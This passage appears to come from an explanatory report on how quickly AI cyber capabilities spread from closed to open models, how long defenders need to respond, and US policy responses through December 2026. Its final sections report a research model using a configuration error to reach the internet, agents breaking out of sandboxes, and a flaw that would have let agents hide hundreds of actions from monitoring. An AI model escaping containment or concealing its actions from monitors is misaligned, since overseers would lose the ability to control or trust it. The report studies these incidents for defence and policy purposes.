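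The lag also depends on the test. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few. It also says that its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly, and that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

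Small Wars Journal's claim that some Chinese models already match Mythos therefore looks wrong for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, beat two leading American models on a test of finding known flaws, but Epoch AI's broader cyber index put it six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. On that estimate, the four-month gap Epoch AI reported could be closer to eight months.

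Release dates are also only a rough guide to when the window for adapting opens and closes. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and outsiders can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. Z.ai, by contrast, delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work and first gave access to selected security partners, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Toner also warns that the window could close suddenly if someone finds a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking.

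Even if open models stay consistently four to seven months behind the best closed models, defenders have only a modest advantage. On AISI's February trend, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open model that far behind could handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the best closed model could.

### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

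Some defences can be put in place within a window of this length. If half of the remaining flaws under attack were fixed every 55 days, the pace in Verizon's data, 21% would be left after four months and 7% after seven. In practice, the last repairs take longer.

A fix can also exist before people can install it. In February 2026, the developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, corrected the cause of a serious flaw in its source code. They didn't know it was a security problem and didn't release a new version at the time. OpenAI's agents found the flaw while testing the company's defences, and updated versions came out only after OpenAI reported it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The correction had existed for about seven months before users could get it in a normal update.

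Publishing a security fix can even help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Automatic updates shorten the delay after a release, but these attacks were possible before it. Firefox's developers could keep fixes secret until they ship or ship them sooner, and one organisation can make either change quickly.

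Biological defences take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days to reach authorization, longer than any lag in the table. Of the measures Toner suggests, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA could begin within months. Vaccines that work against many related viruses could take years, so defenders have to start on them before anyone knows which capability will make them urgent.

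Toner thought that society's time to adapt had already begun, because AI companies could foresee models that would help beginners make known pathogens. In the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help. If that result holds for newer models, defenders have had more time than she expected.

### Why forecasts may underrate adaptation

*Always Account for Adaptation* argues that many predictions of AI-driven chaos wrongly assume a passive society. Its author made the same mistake in early 2020, expecting COVID-19 to overwhelm a society that would not react. Other shoppers in a Helsinki supermarket seemed unconcerned at the time, but a week later the bean shelf was empty. Most countries reacted strongly to the virus, and for most people the reaction shaped those years more than the disease did. AI might similarly do much of its harm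 through the cost and inconvenience of precautions.

The essay applies this to cyberattacks. Most people have poor security, yet few have been seriously harmed by hackers. The author concludes that people have sensibly put little effort into a minor problem, so if AI makes attacks more common, they can still easily improve their security a great deal. They can use stronger login checks, distrust links and, at worst, go back to cash. People who use AI agents can let them read only approved websites.

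Small attacks may also expose a weakness before anyone exploits it on a large scale. If false texts published online could easily corrupt AI models, advertisers and political groups would do this constantly, and users would learn not to trust them. By the time a hostile state tried the same method, few people would rely on the models.

This argument is strongest for frequent, small attacks, because people can learn from each one. It is weaker for a state or terrorist group that saves its best method for one large attack. The COVID-19 example also supports the view that society's response makes extreme losses rarer more than the view that it caps them. The model of Watson and colleagues still implies about 18 million deaths by the end of 2021, despite an enormous response.

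Improving security can also be difficult. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the objection that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. A reader who commented on the essay doubted that people have learned to see through AI-made material, and thought there has been no great deepfake scandal because few people have tried to cause one.

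According to the essay, adaptation could still fail if a capability is secret, concentrated in a few hands and sudden. The author expects this situation to be brief because aggressive use would reveal the capability. But the three conditions tend to occur together, so the author gives some probability to a future in which all of them hold.

This exception complicates Toner's advice. Keeping a new model private gives society more time to adapt, but it also concentrates the capability, and outsiders can't prepare for something they don't know exists. Restricted access therefore helps defenders most when the developer or an outside tester publishes what the model can do and organisations that run essential services can use it first.

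The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They prefer measures that would help in many possible futures over tight control of models. A companion piece, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, uses nuclear weapons to show how difficult such control can be. Limiting their spread has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The limits were partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

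Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change fits businesses better than attackers. A hospital needs contracts, training and safety checks before it can use a new AI system, but a criminal can start on the day a model becomes available. They also argue that defenders can use AI to find flaws first. The Brotli and Firefox cases suggest that finding a flaw is often no longer the slowest step, since the fix still has to reach users.

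### Why learning may come too late

A society can learn from an attack only if it survives with enough capacity left to change something. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common, because complex and closely connected systems fail in ways nobody foresees. He thinks small incidents can be a good sign, since people learn from them, but warns that the damage suffered while learning could become too great for a company or even a country to bear.

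If attacks followed the historical curve for epidemics, small events would usually come first. With alpha at 0.71, about one event in 135 is more than 1,000 times the minimum size, so the chance that any of the first ten is that large is only about 7%. This estimate assumes that one process produces both small and large events. A group that already has a weapon able to kill millions has little reason to use a weaker one first. However, Aum Shinrikyo attacked Matsumoto before Tokyo, and the police missed the warning.

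Laws also slow defenders more than attackers. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, considered whether AI systems under human control could stop hostile ones. A private security company may defend its clients' computers but can legally do little beyond that. Police can act only after someone breaks the law, and only on their own territory. An army that acts abroad risks starting a war. A hostile AI could spread to any server it can break into and pay people with stolen money.

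otto.barten and Martin were writing about AI systems powerful enough to take over the world, but human criminals also ignore borders that police must respect. They acknowledge that defenders may have advantages too, such as legal access to money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of authorities, and they consider the overall balance uncertain. Their other concern is that an attacker might need to win in only one area, such as biology or computer security. Strong defences elsewhere would then be no help.

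Defences also differ between countries. According to Small Wars Journal, Sweden and Taiwan are better prepared than the United States to support their citizens during a disaster or war. A blackout mostly harms the country where it happens, but a pathogen that escapes control in one badly prepared country can spread to all the others. Jackson suggests that governments have a selfish reason to catch up, because a country that limits the damage from AI could benefit more in the long run than one that develops the technology first.

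### What the 2026 incidents changed

Companies reacted within weeks. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During that pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

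METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, reported further problems, including a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

These pauses gave the rest of society little extra time, since eleven days is less than a tenth of a four-month lag. Axios reported in August that some American companies were slowing their releases while Chinese ones pressed ahead. If open-weight developers don't depend on the leading models, a pause at the frontier delays new capabilities but leaves society less time to adapt between when they appear and when they spread.

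Binding rules moved more slowly. The table lists the main American measures up to early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access | In force, voluntary |
| Accord between the White House and AI companies, September | Internal and external auditors assess safety | Signed, voluntary |
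| Anthropic's draft bill | Lets a judge halt a model that poses an extreme near-term risk | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act, 10 November | Requires a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | In committee |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Create a regulator that could block dangerous models | Not passed |

The June order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Next Web reported in August that the voluntary framework did not seem to cover open-weight models, although releasing them ends the time society has to adapt before a capability spreads. The American AI Security Act would give the government up to 60 days to review a model, and developers could release it if the government missed the deadline.

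Anthropic's draft AI safety bill sets a high bar for blocking a model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The firm notes that none of the disclosed incidents had caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths.

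Political support for binding rules grew. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to set binding standards and let states go further, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". By December, none of the three strongest bills overrode stricter state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

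Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in an exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the result may partly reflect opposition to local construction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects more bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain, because President Trump still controls the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged companies to police themselves. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act sooner.

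Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December, 141 days after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in. That is longer than the average four-month lag Epoch AI found for open models. However, the agents involved included an unreleased model, so open models may not have caught up with it by then.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI became faster at stopping incidents. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main intrusion to discover that its own agents were responsible. Press Trust of India dated the agent's later escape to 20 September, the same day the 11-day pause began. But this is only one case, and the September escape happened in a training run that OpenAI was already watching. Hugging Face's faster alerts could also shorten its next response.

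Evidence from other organisations is much thinner. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it found these cases by reviewing its own records, so the warnings don't show that the organisations have become better at detecting intruders. In December the NSA urged immediate upgrades to encryption, and a White House task force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senate negotiators had also proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. Encryption upgrades and better-funded defenders could eventually make attacks easier to stop, but in early December these measures were still requests and proposals.
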